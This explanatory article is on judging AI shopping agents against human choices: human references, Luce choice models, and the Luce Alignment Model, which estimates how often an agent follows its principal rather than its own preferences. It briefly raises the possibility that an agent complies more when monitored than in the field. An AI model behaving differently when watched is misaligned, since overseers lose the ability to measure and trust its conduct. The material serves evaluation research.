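# Using surveys and learned models of human choice to evaluate AI agents

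## What is compared when an AI agent is judged against people

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as searching, filling in forms, booking and paying. The person it chooses for is its principal. When a task involves choosing between options, an evaluator can test the agent by comparing its choices with human choices, which are called the human reference. Several things can serve as this reference, and an agent can match one but not another.

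Suppose a user, Maya, tells an agent to buy headphones for the train and to spend no more than $150. The agent is meant to choose as she would, but she has not mentioned comfort, battery life or colour, and she probably could not list every feature she cares about. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls an agent in this position a "proxy consumer" and compares its instructions to a contract, because people cannot specify in advance what they would prefer from a very large range of products, just as they cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. The agent never observes the missing preferences directly, so it has to infer them from other evidence. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) lists the usual sources: the prompt, earlier context, past behaviour and whatever demographic details are available.

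So far, few shoppers let AI handle an entire purchase. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. The payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compared this with the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same shopping days a year earlier.

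### Four human references

Say the agent has narrowed Maya's search to three products. One is an over-ear, noise-cancelling pair at $140. Another is a set of wireless earbuds at $90. The last is a wired pair at $60, under a banner that counts down to the end of a sale. The human reference could then be any of the following:

- **The user's own choice.** Left to herself, Maya would buy the wired pair, because countdown banners work on her.
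- **The average choice.** Among buyers in general, 50% take the over-ear pair, 30% the earbuds and 20% the wired pair.
- **The delegated choice**, meaning what people want an agent to choose for them. Maya has asked for something that fits in a coat pocket and has told the agent to ignore sales pressure, which points to the earbuds.
- **The competent choice.** A careful shopper acting for Maya would notice that her phone has no headphone socket, rule out the wired pair and accept either of the others.

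| The agent buys | User's own choice | Most common choice | Delegated choice | Competent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-ear pair | fails | matches | fails | passes |
| Earbuds | fails | fails | matches | passes |
| Wired pair | matches | fails | fails | fails |

Evaluators most easily confuse the average choice with the user's own. Suppose 50% of buyers choose an over-ear pair of headphones, and two other pairs get 30% and 20%. An agent that always buys the over-ear pair will agree with half of all buyers. An agent that picks at random in proportion to these shares will reproduce the market shares exactly, but will agree with a buyer only 38% of the time on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). So an agent can match the market more closely while matching individual buyers less often.

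Language models tend to buy the same thing for everybody. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' recommendations in short scenarios with the preferences of human participants. Even where people split about evenly between two actions, repeated samples from a single model usually agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped to build agents meant to answer as they would. These agents also matched their users better in scenarios where people gave similar answers, and where the description of the individual therefore mattered less. A high match rate in such scenarios is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything about its user, so scenarios where people disagree are more informative.

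People may want to delegate only part of a choice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of agents across nine areas of life. Respondents often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. Those who worried that automation would take away personal fulfilment wanted less automation. Someone who enjoys choosing headphones may want only a shortlist, and a test that scores only completed purchases cannot measure that preference.

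The payment company Visa measures the competent choice in its benchmark for shopping agents. Visa (2026) ran 22 models from 12 laboratories through 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. The model had to work out the customer's needs through conversation and decline to buy if nothing suited. To rule out lucky guesses, it also had to uncover enough information to justify its decision. The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Wahba notes that many of the wrong purchases came from agents that misread the customer or did not know what to ask, for example whether a television was suitable for games. However, a pass means only that the product met the shopper's needs. Two quite different televisions might both meet those needs when the shopper wanted only one of them.

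AI researchers also use the phrase "human baseline" for a measure of skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and recording how well they do. It suggests testing a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and how much time the participants were allowed. Most of this is good practice for any comparison with people, because a difference in the interface or the information available can change the result.

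The scoring is different, however. A skill test has right answers that do not depend on who is taking it, and a system that beats the human baseline has done well. When the test is whether an agent chose as Maya would, her choice is the right answer, so the agent cannot do better than she did, and any other choice counts as a mismatch, even one she would have been grateful for. The people sampled should also differ, since a panel of audio engineers would be a good skill baseline for judging sound quality but a poor guide to what Maya would buy. Only the competent choice is close to a skill baseline.

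### Menus, choice probabilities and the Luce rule

A menu is the set of options available in one choice, here the three pairs of headphones. An option's choice probability is the fraction of times a person or model would choose it if offered the same menu many times. Probabilities are needed because both people and language models sometimes choose differently from the same menu.

The simplest widely used model of choice probabilities is the Luce rule, or logit, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who formulated it in 1959. It gives every option x a positive number u(x), its utility, and makes the chance of choosing x from a menu S proportional to that number:

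p(x, S) = u(x) / (sum of u(y) over all options y in S)

If the over-ear pair has a utility of 5, the earbuds 3 and the wired pair 2, the utilities add up to 10, and the probabilities of choosing them are 50%, 30% and 20%. Only the ratios matter, so utilities of 50, 30 and 20 would produce the same probabilities.

Now the wired pair sells out. The remaining utilities add up to 8, so the probabilities become 5/8 (62.5%) for the over-ear pair and 3/8 (37.5%) for the earbuds. Both have risen, but the odds between them are still 5 to 3. Under every Luce rule, the relative odds of two options do not change when other options join or leave the menu. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) builds on it in the Luce Alignment Model, which treats an agent's choices as a mixture of its principal's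 Luce rule and its own.

IIA is convenient but often false. Suppose the shop starts to list the over-ear pair twice, in black and in white, each with a utility of 5. The utilities now add up to 15, so the Luce rule cuts the earbuds' share from 30% to 20%. But buyers who don't care about colour would still choose the earbuds 30% of the time and split the over-ear pair's 50% evenly between the two colours. The odds of choosing the black pair over the earbuds would then fall from 5:3 to 5:6, whereas under IIA they would stay the same. Shops sell many near-duplicates, so this is a practical problem when using the rule to predict purchases.

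AI researchers mostly know the Luce rule as "Boltzmann rationality", which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of imperfect human choice in their field. It makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × expected utility), which is the Luce rule with u(x) equal to that exponential. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best one approaches 100%. Doubling β squares the weights, so 5, 3 and 2 become 25, 9 and 4, and the over-ear pair's share rises from 50% to about 66%.

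Market shares of 50%, 30% and 20% can come from shoppers who each waver between three options with those probabilities, or from shoppers who each have a settled favourite. The shares alone do not distinguish the two cases, but an agent can expect to match a wavering shopper's next choice at most half the time, whereas an agent that knows its user could always match the choice of a shopper with a settled favourite.

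### Where the human choices come from

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, while a revealed preference is what their actual choices imply they want. Economists have traditionally given more weight to revealed preferences. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* explains that this is because what people say may not predict what they do, and because the survey situation can affect their answers.

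People's choices and their written descriptions of what they want can also be compared as instructions to an agent. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. In their experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose. One AI agent saw only a person's choices, and another saw only the prompt. Each then predicted what the person would pick from 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the prompt 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

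Three points is a small gap, and subjects differed. About half conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better with the prompt, and for the rest it made no difference. The more striking result is that two observed choices were enough to equal the prompt. When subjects had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the more accurate one about as often as they would have by chance. The choices were between lotteries, so the results may not carry over to purchases such as headphones. A prompt may do better when the user has a definite requirement such as a price limit.

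An evaluator who needs a human reference has four ways to get one:

- **Observe** what people choose, in an experiment or in purchase records.
- **Ask** them, in a survey.
- **Predict** their choices with a learned choice model, a statistical or AI model fitted to earlier human choices.
- **Assume** that the agent follows its user, on the ground that competition or the law would punish one that did not.

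In what Suleymanov calls a laboratory setting, the evaluator has human choices, real or synthetic, as well as the agent's. In a field setting, the evaluator has only the agent's choices and must rely more on assumptions.

### Human choice as a flawed standard

For many purchases, people's own preferences are the only standard that can settle whether a choice was good. No expert can tell Maya that she is wrong to like earbuds, and a standard taken from her own choices keeps the evaluator's tastes out of the verdict. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that revealed preferences also have practical advantages: the agent has access to the data, it can respond to situations as they arise, and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want to move the field away from preferences, call the assumption that people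 act to satisfy them "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics.

The main objection is that people choose badly, and often in predictable ways. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them because they do not know the consequences, are addicted or care too little about the future. They also scale down their wishes to fit poor circumstances, so a record of their choices can understate what they want or deserve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add standard findings from psychology: people respond to how a choice is framed, anchor on the first number they see, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge high and low probabilities. The randomness in a Luce rule scatters choices around the best option, so it does not cover errors like these, which push choices in a consistent direction, as a countdown banner does.

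Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a version of the objection. They trained models to predict which news articles a person would actually want to read and which that person would ideally want to read, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. The main comparison was among the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions led to different articles. Of those who got the "actual" recommendation, 52% chose to read it, against 40% for the "ideal" one, and they enjoyed it more. Yet after reading, the "ideal" group rated themselves better off (3.91 against 3.20 on a seven-point scale), felt their time had been better spent and were more willing to use the service again. An evaluator who scored the two systems by agreement with people's choices would have ranked the "actual" one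 higher, contrary to readers' own later judgment of which left them better off. The evidence is limited to one article per person and relies on self-reports, but *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also found that young adults were more satisfied with social media feeds built on what they said they wanted.

One response, which *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) adopts, is to give a person two utility functions, one for what they genuinely want and one for how they behave. The two are hard to tell apart. Gabriel considers using informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if rational and well informed, but notes that this requires correcting people's actual choices, so the standard no longer rests on observation alone. Choice data cannot show what corrections to make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's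 result that the behaviour of someone who pursues their preferences is equally consistent with their wanting the opposite and systematically choosing against it. Even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out this absurd reading.

It is also not always clear what counts as a mistake. Many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so these preferences together violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Ellis and Huang treat such reversals as biases, and an agent that learned from these people's choices would learn the reversals too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational person must obey the theory. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) considers human departures from textbook rationality more broadly, including concern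 for others, limited attention and weak self-control, and holds that some lower people's welfare while others raise it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the user's preferences with the ideal of a good assistant, a norm for the role that everyone with a stake in it would have to negotiate. This standard is close to the competent choice, and it would excuse an agent for ignoring the countdown banner. But it also lets other people partly decide what is good for Maya, which relying on her preferences was meant to avoid. If her agent passes over the wired headphones she would have bought, its match rate falls. Whether the agent let her down also depends on facts that can't be inferred from her choice, such as whether she would have returned them.

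## Deciding what human data the measurement needs

How much human data an evaluator needs depends on what they want to learn. One human choice per menu is enough to measure how often an agent buys what its user would have bought. To explain why the agent's choices differ from the user's, the evaluator also needs choices between products whose features vary, choices from overlapping menus, or some record of what the user believed about the products.

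### Match rates, trade-offs and beliefs

A match rate is the share of menus on which the agent and the person pick the same option. It is easy to measure, but it depends on which menus are in the test. Suppose Maya would pay up to $3 for each extra hour of battery life, while her agent buys as if an hour were worth $1. If ten extra hours cost $8, both choose the longer-lasting option. If they cost $40, neither does. A test made up of such menus gives a match rate of 100%, even though Maya would pay $20 for the ten hours and the agent would not.

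*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar gap in 12 language models. When a scenario stressed pleasure over function, the models chose the premium product more often, as people do. In people, this shift comes with less sensitivity to price and more to quality. The models' sensitivity to price and quality did not reliably change in the same way, even when their choices shifted as people's do.

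An evaluator can compare the trade-offs a person makes with those an agent makes. This requires many choices in which the features vary and a formula that turns those choices into weights, but the person and the agent don't need to face identical menus. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how people divide up a day. Its human data came from 4,307 people in the American Time Use Survey, who on average spent 247 minutes on work, 266 on leisure, 578 on sleep and personal care, and 349 on everything else. *XChoice* gave five language models each person's age, sex, race, education and income and asked how someone like that would spend the 1,440 minutes in a day. It then fitted the same choice model to the human data and the language models' answers and compared the weights.

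Cosine similarity measured how closely each model's weights agreed with people's. It is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Claude 3.7 came closest to people, with a similarity of 0.78 for work, while Qwen 2.5 had negative similarity for all three main activities. Some of the largest gaps were for particular groups. Living with a spouse had a weight of −0.236 on people's work time, relative to "other" activities, but +0.046 in GPT-4o's answers. For Black respondents, the weight on leisure was +0.164 in the human data and −0.119 in DeepSeek-V3's answers.

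Weights like these are useful only if they stay stable when conditions change. When Qi and colleagues slightly altered the racial mix of the sample, their estimates changed by about 15%, compared with 75% for an ordinary regression. There are still two reasons for caution. First, the researchers prompted the models to maximise happiness, whereas the survey recorded what people had done. Second, the published formula makes each activity's share of the day proportional to its weighted score but sets every weight for "other" activities to zero, which would leave no time for them. The fitted model must therefore differ in some way from the published one.

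Sometimes a single number describes the trade-off. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios and estimated how much return each model would give up to avoid risk. All were risk averse, but the most averse penalised risk nearly four times as heavily as the least. Measuring this required no human data. An evaluator choosing a model for a particular investor needs human choices only to estimate the same number for that investor.

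An agent with the right weights can still make the wrong purchase if it has its facts wrong. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated wrong weights from wrong beliefs in medical diagnosis. The models it tested could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of (1 − p) × the loss from a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected loss of p × the loss from a missed case. A model's decision alone doesn't show which probability and weights produced it. A model might rule the illness out because it puts the chance of illness at 10% and treats a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1, ruling the illness out then has an expected loss of 0.5, against 0.9 for diagnosing it. But it might also rule the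 illness out because it puts the chance at 40% and treats both errors as equally bad (0.4 against 0.6).

Yamin and colleagues asked each model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then found the costs that best explained the decisions given the probabilities. Across four models, these fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked accounted for only 24% to 60%. An agent's choices are therefore better evidence of what it values than its own reports.

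The separation was not clean, though. Telling a model the true probability should have changed only its beliefs, but it also changed the fitted costs, so that the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. Predictions that assumed only the beliefs had changed were negatively correlated with the actual improvement (−0.26). When the predictions allowed the costs to change too, the correlation rose to 0.75.

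For a shopping agent, this approach requires facts about the products as well as the user's priorities. If the agent buys the wired headphones because it thinks Maya's phone has a socket for them, it has a fact wrong. If it knows the phone has no socket and buys them because of the sale banner, the problem is its preferences. If Maya buys them herself, the evaluator has to find out what she believed about her phone before treating her choice as evidence of what she wants.

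| Measure | Human data it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | One choice per menu | Why the agent and the person differ |
| Trade-off comparison | Many choices between options with varied features | Whether the assumed formula is right |
| Beliefs and preferences | The person's priorities and beliefs, plus the true facts | Whether changing one also changes the other |
| Luce Alignment Model, laboratory | Choice probabilities over every option | Compliance and alignment, if agent and person choose identically |
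| Luce Alignment Model, field | None, or one reliable preference | Which preferences are the person's, if there is no human data |

### The Luce Alignment Model

Suleymanov asks something that none of the other measures answer: when an agent departs from what its user wants, how often is it following the user at all? In his Luce Alignment Model, the agent chooses by the principal's preferences with probability alpha and by its own with probability 1 − alpha. Both sets of preferences follow the Luce rule. For any option x in a menu S,

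p_AI(x, S) = α × p_H(x, S) + (1 − α) × p_A(x, S)

Here p_AI is the agent behavior the evaluator observes, p_H is the human's Luce rule with utilities u, and p_A is the agent's own Luce rule with utilities v. Alpha is the agent's compliance, and its alignment is how closely v resembles u. An agent with alpha equal to 1 gives a user the same result as an agent whose own preferences match the user's exactly.

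Suleymanov's first example has three options, which could be three pairs of headphones, x, y and z. These are the observed choice probabilities, with the options in alphabetical order within each menu:

| | {x, y, z} | {x, y} | {x, z} | {y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/15, 8/15 | 1/2, 1/2 | 8/15, 7/15 |
| Human | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 3/5, 2/5 | 3/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3 |

The human's choices satisfy IIA because the odds of x over y are 3 to 2 whether or not z is available. The agent's odds are 7 to 8 without z and 1 to 1 with z, so its choices violate IIA.

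The human's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the agent's own are 1, 2 and 3, and the agent follows the human's preferences half the time. When only x and y are on offer, half of the choices therefore come from each set of preferences. Adding z takes away a sixth of the choices that follow the human's preferences, since z is the human's least favourite, but half of those that follow the agent's own. Of the choices that still fall on x or y, five in eight now follow the human's preferences, which favour x, so the odds between x and y move towards x.

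An IIA violation is informative because, in the model, it can occur only if the agent is both partly compliant and has different preferences from its principal. If alpha is 0 or 1, the agent follows a single Luce rule, which always satisfies IIA. If u and v are proportional, the two Luce rules are identical, so mixing them changes nothing. An agent that satisfies IIA but chooses differently from its principal must therefore have an alpha of 0. If it satisfies IIA and chooses identically, we cannot tell from the data whether it is compliant or has the same preferences.

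### Deriving alpha

To get a number, take two menus, S and T, that both contain x and y. For any two choice rules p and q, define

G(p, q) = p(x, S) × q(y, T) − p(y, S) × q(x, T)

This is zero if p's odds of x over y in S equal q's odds in T. So G(p_H, p_H) and G(p_A, p_A) are both zero, because each compares a Luce rule with itself. The sum K = G(p_H, p_A) + G(p_A, p_H) measures how the two rules interact.

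The evaluator can calculate two quantities from the observed choices. One is the size of the agent's own IIA violation:

Δ = G(p_AI, p_AI)

Replacing p_AI with the mixture gives four terms. The two that compare a rule with itself disappear, which leaves Δ = α(1 − α)K. The other quantity compares the agent with the human in both directions:

Φ = G(p_AI, p_H) + G(p_H, p_AI)

The human's comparison with itself again disappears, which leaves Φ = (1 − α)K. Dividing one by the other removes everything unknown except alpha:

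α = Δ / Φ

In the example, let S contain all three options and T only x and y. Then

Δ = 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45

Φ = (1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45

so alpha is 1/2. The evaluator can now subtract the human part from the agent's choices to see what the agent does when it follows its own preferences. For x in the full menu, that is (1/3 − 1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/6. The same calculation gives 1/3 for y and 1/2 for z, so the agent's own utilities are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, the reverse of the human's ranking.

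A match rate would barely show this. If the human and the agent each chose once from the full menu, they would agree a third of the time. A perfectly compliant agent would agree with the human only 39% of the time, because the human's own choices vary, and an agent that ignored the human completely would still agree 28% of the time.

The method needs surprisingly little human data. If people follow a Luce rule, their choices from one menu containing every option are enough to recover u and predict their choices from any smaller menu. Testing whether they follow a Luce rule requires at least one more menu that has two options in common with the first.

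### When the human data are wrong

Suppose the evaluator relies on a survey that gives human utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, when the true values are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. These utilities imply that the human chooses the three options from the full menu about 45%, 36% and 18% of the time, a modest error from the true 50%, 33% and 17%. A survey of 120 people could easily be off by this much by chance.

With the agent's choices unchanged, the formula now gives:

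| Options compared | Δ | Φ | Estimated alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1/45 | 53/1485 | 33/53, about 0.62 |
| y and z | −1/45 | −19/495 | 11/19, about 0.58 |
| x and z | 0 | −1/154 | 0 |

An error of less than five percentage points in the human data has raised the estimate of alpha from 0.50 to around 0.6. It also distorts the estimate of the agent's own preferences. Using 0.62, the evaluator would conclude that the agent's own utility for z is about 4.4 times its utility for x, instead of 3 times. The error therefore makes the agent look more compliant than it is, but also makes its own preferences look further from its principal's than they are.

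The estimates disagree, so either the model does not hold or the human data are wrong; otherwise, every pair of options that reveals a violation would give the same alpha. With correct data, the comparison of x and z gives zero divided by zero, because adding y takes a third of the choices from each set of preferences and leaves the mixture unchanged. A nonzero denominator therefore means that something is wrong. Suleymanov makes agreement between the estimates of alpha one of the model's axioms, which also require alpha to lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's recovered choice probabilities to be positive.

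Sampling noise can hide the warning. Even with perfect human data and 10,000 agent choices from each of the two menus, the standard error of alpha in this example is about 0.05, which is larger than the gap between 0.62 and 0.58. It would take roughly 2,250 choices from each menu just for the agent's IIA violation to reach twice its standard error.

Luce ran into the same difficulty. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that his own rough calculation suggested a test of IIA would need thousands of choices. The paper proves that the number needed to rule out every possible violation grows at least in proportion to the square root of the combined size of all the menus. That square root is about 71 with ten options and about 127,000 with 30. The test needs far fewer choices if the evaluator decides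 in advance to check only certain pairs and triples, which is all Suleymanov's formula requires.

Agents can easily supply thousands of choices. Buchanan and Foster did not need repeated choices from models whose internal workings they could inspect, because they could read the probabilities directly. Repeated choices are harder to get from people. Maya will not choose headphones 2,000 times, and if she did, she would remember her earlier answers. Evaluators usually have to estimate human probabilities from many people making a few choices each, which causes a separate problem when those people have different tastes.

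### Using the agent's choices alone

In the field setting, the evaluator sees only what the agent chose. Suleymanov shows that these choices are almost always enough to recover both sets of preferences when there are at least four options and the choices violate IIA. The evaluator still can't tell which set belongs to whom, because swapping u with v and alpha with 1 − alpha leaves the formula for the agent's choices unchanged.

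His second example has four options, x, y, z and t. The human's utilities are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the agent's are 1, 4/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and alpha is 3/4. Only the agent's choices are visible. From the full menu, it picks x, y, z and t with probabilities 1/6, 5/24, 7/24 and 1/3.

To recover the utilities, set both the human's and the agent's utility for x to 1, since only ratios matter. Then make a guess, k, at the human's utility for y and calculate

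D(S) = k × p_AI(x, S) − p_AI(y, S)

for each menu S that contains x and y. If k is correct, the human part of the mixture cancels out. What remains is a constant divided by the total of the agent's own utilities in that menu, so 1/D(S) is proportional to that total. Totals add up in a predictable way: the four options together plus {x, y} come to the same as {x, y, z} plus {x, y, t}. The correct k must therefore satisfy

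1/D({x, y, z, t}) + 1/D({x, y}) = 1/D({x, y, z}) + 1/D({x, y, t})

The same argument works if we swap the two sets of preferences, so the agent's utility for y also satisfies the equation. Multiplying out gives a cubic equation, and in the example its solutions are 2, 4/5 and about 1.34. Two of these are the actual utilities and one is spurious.

Consistency across options shows which one to discard. Each pair of candidates implies a value for alpha. For option y, the pair 2 and 4/5 implies 3/4 or 1/4, the pair 2 and 1.34 implies about 0.41 or 0.59, and the last pair implies an impossible value. Repeating the exercise for z and t gives other spurious values, but 3/4 or 1/4 comes up every time. That leaves two explanations:

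- The human prefers t to z to y to x, and the agent follows those preferences 75% of the time.
- The human prefers x to y to z to t, and the agent follows those preferences 25% of the time.

Both explanations fit every choice the agent makes, however many the evaluator collects, but the evaluator can decide between them with one reliable fact about the human. If the human is known to prefer t to x, only the first explanation is possible. Any pair of options would work here because the two rankings are exact opposites. In general, the fact has to concern something on which the two sets of preferences differ.

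Even one observed purchase helps distinguish the two explanations. The human picks t over x five times out of six under the first explanation and one time in six under the second. One purchase of t therefore multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by 5, and two independent purchases multiply them by 25. In the laboratory setting, by contrast, estimates of the human's choice probabilities have to be accurate to within a few percentage points.

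Assuming that alpha is above one half also picks out the first explanation without any human data. One could defend this assumption by arguing that competition drives out agents that mostly ignore their users. But if the assumption is wrong, the result is reversed, so an agent that follows its principal a quarter of the time is judged to do so three quarters of the time. The same reversal happens if the one "reliable" fact is false. When alpha is exactly one half, the assumption cannot separate the two sets of preferences.

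Even without the labels, the evaluator learns how far apart the two sets of preferences are, which is a measure of misalignment. Suleymanov suggests comparing alpha between the laboratory and the field, since an agent might follow its principal more closely when someone is monitoring it. The human preferences measured in the laboratory would then also supply the missing label, if the people and products are comparable.

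*Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) gives an idea of how much data is needed to recover two Luce rules from their mixture, though it does not discuss AI. The number of observations its method needs grows with the cube of the number of options, and halving the error takes four times as many observations. The paper also found that with only three options, two different pairs of Luce rules can occasionally produce identical choices.

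### When choices break the model's assumptions

Language models violate IIA even when they have no principal, which contradicts the assumption made so far that only partial compliance causes violations. Buchanan and Foster gave their 12 models no principal and asked them to choose between two portfolios, then added a third with a lower return and more risk than either. On their index, 1 means that the odds between the original two did not change, and 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three. The models' averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, which made IIA one of the weakest of the six properties tested. The same models always gave the better option the higher probability when one portfolio clearly beat the other. They answered with a single word and no reasoning, so a shopping agent that deliberates may do better or worse.

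Some of these violations come from the page layout, because adding a product also moves other products up or down the list. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that when agents chose among three products, being listed first lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. Evaluators can remove this effect by showing the options in every order. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position in their IIA test, and the violations remained.

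In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a more careful test on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Jev sorted bank customers' messages and other short texts into categories, and the researchers measured how much the odds between the correct category and its strongest rival shifted when they added another option. Because Jev's answers vary from run to run, the odds can appear to shift even when the added option has no effect. To correct for this, they ran each menu twice and subtracted the average squared difference between repeated runs from the squared shift. This gives an unbiased estimate of the squared systematic shift.

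Every kind of added option changed the odds between the other options. Even an irrelevant news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed them by more than 20%. The Luce Alignment Model cannot produce so large a change. If alpha is one half, an option that attracts 0.1% of the agent's choices can take at most 0.2% of the choices made under either set of preferences, so it can change the odds between two others by only about 0.2%. This suggests checking any agent by adding an option that almost nobody would pick. If the odds change a lot, the agent's IIA violations have a source outside the model, and the alpha calculated from them is unreliable.

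People break the assumption as well. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson in which shoppers chose about equally between a cheap, low-quality camera and a mid-range one. When another group could also buy an expensive, high-quality camera, about a quarter chose the cheap one, half the mid-range one and a quarter the expensive one, which doubled the odds of the mid-range camera over the cheap one. Options that hardly anyone wants can have a similar effect. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, laypeople deciding which patient should get a ventilator chose patient A over patient B by 63% to 37%. When a third patient was added, 1% chose that patient, and A and B got 49% each. The effect was much smaller, and not statistically significant, when the same study asked laypeople about a drug. For brands,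 though, a meta-analysis in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* found violations of IIA throughout when decoys were added.

As a result, Suleymanov's formula makes a perfect copy of someone who violates IIA look half compliant, whatever the size of the violation. If an agent copies the camera buyers perfectly, G(p_AI, p_H) and G(p_H, p_AI) both equal Δ, so Φ is exactly twice Δ. With the cheap and mid-range cameras, Δ is −1/8 and Φ is −1/4, which gives an alpha of one half. Comparing estimates across pairs of options doesn't expose the mistake, because they all equal one half. Identical data sets would alert an evaluator, but sampling noise makes them differ slightly. An evaluator can avoid the mistake by testing the human choices for IIA before calculating alpha, as the model's axioms require. This test needs human data from more than one menu.

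Average violations may not describe individual users well. In an experiment reported in *Attraction to similar options*, a decoy raised the chance of choosing the option it resembled from 50% to 52% on average. Only 7 of the 38 participants had results distinguishable from chance, and some of those showed the opposite effect. *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for "Reversal" Effects in Behavioral Research* (Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch, 2000) raises the possibility that differences between people can account for apparent reversals of preference.

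Such differences can also make faithful agents look misaligned. Suppose that 75% of a shop's customers have utilities of 1, 2, 4 and 5 for four products, and the other 25% have utilities of 1, 4/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Each customer has an agent that follows its user perfectly. When pooled, the agents' purchases are identical to those in Suleymanov's second example. An evaluator who treated them as one agent's purchases for one user would report an alpha of 3/4 and conclude that the agent's own preferences were the reverse of its user's. Economists use the same kind of mixture, called a mixed logit, to describe populations with varied tastes. An evaluator cannot distinguish the two cases from the pooled data, but can do so with separate records for each user. In the mixed population, each agent's purchases satisfy IIA, whereas a misaligned, partly compliant agent's purchases for a single user violate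 it.

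## Checking that people and the agent face the same decision

If an agent and a person choose differently, they may have different preferences, or they may have faced different decision environments. A decision environment consists of the options, the information shown, the actions and time allowed, the stakes and the wording of the task. An evaluator who overlooks a difference in environment can mistake it for a difference in preferences. Differences in environment and preferences can also cancel out, so that an agent whose preferences differ from its user's appears to match them.

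Testing conditions can change whether an AI model outperforms people, even when the questions have right answers. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about images. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it. They answered 66.9% of questions correctly under the hardest combination of conditions and 81.0% under the easiest. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people under the hardest combination and only six under the easiest.

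An evaluator can compare the people's environment with the agent's, feature by feature. Where a feature differs, the evaluator can test whether the difference matters by showing people what the agent sees, showing the agent what people see, or randomising the feature for both and checking whether the gap between their choices changes.

| Feature | How a mismatch arises | Likely bias | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
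| Options | The agent misreads, overlooks or never finds a product | The agent seems to reject products it never considered | Offer one product at a time; give people the agent's shortlist |
| Information and format | People see photographs and layout, while the agent reads text | The agent leans harder on price, ratings and wording | Give people the text alone; give the agent screenshots |
| Permitted actions | One side has to choose, while the other can decline or keep searching | The side with the forced choice looks more responsive | Offer both sides both sets of actions |
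| Order | Products appear in different positions, or one at a time | Position can pass for a preference or hide one | Randomise the order and report each position separately |
| Time and memory | One side is rushed or works from notes | The rushed side misses details; notes favour whatever is easy to write down | Vary people's time and the agent's reasoning effort |
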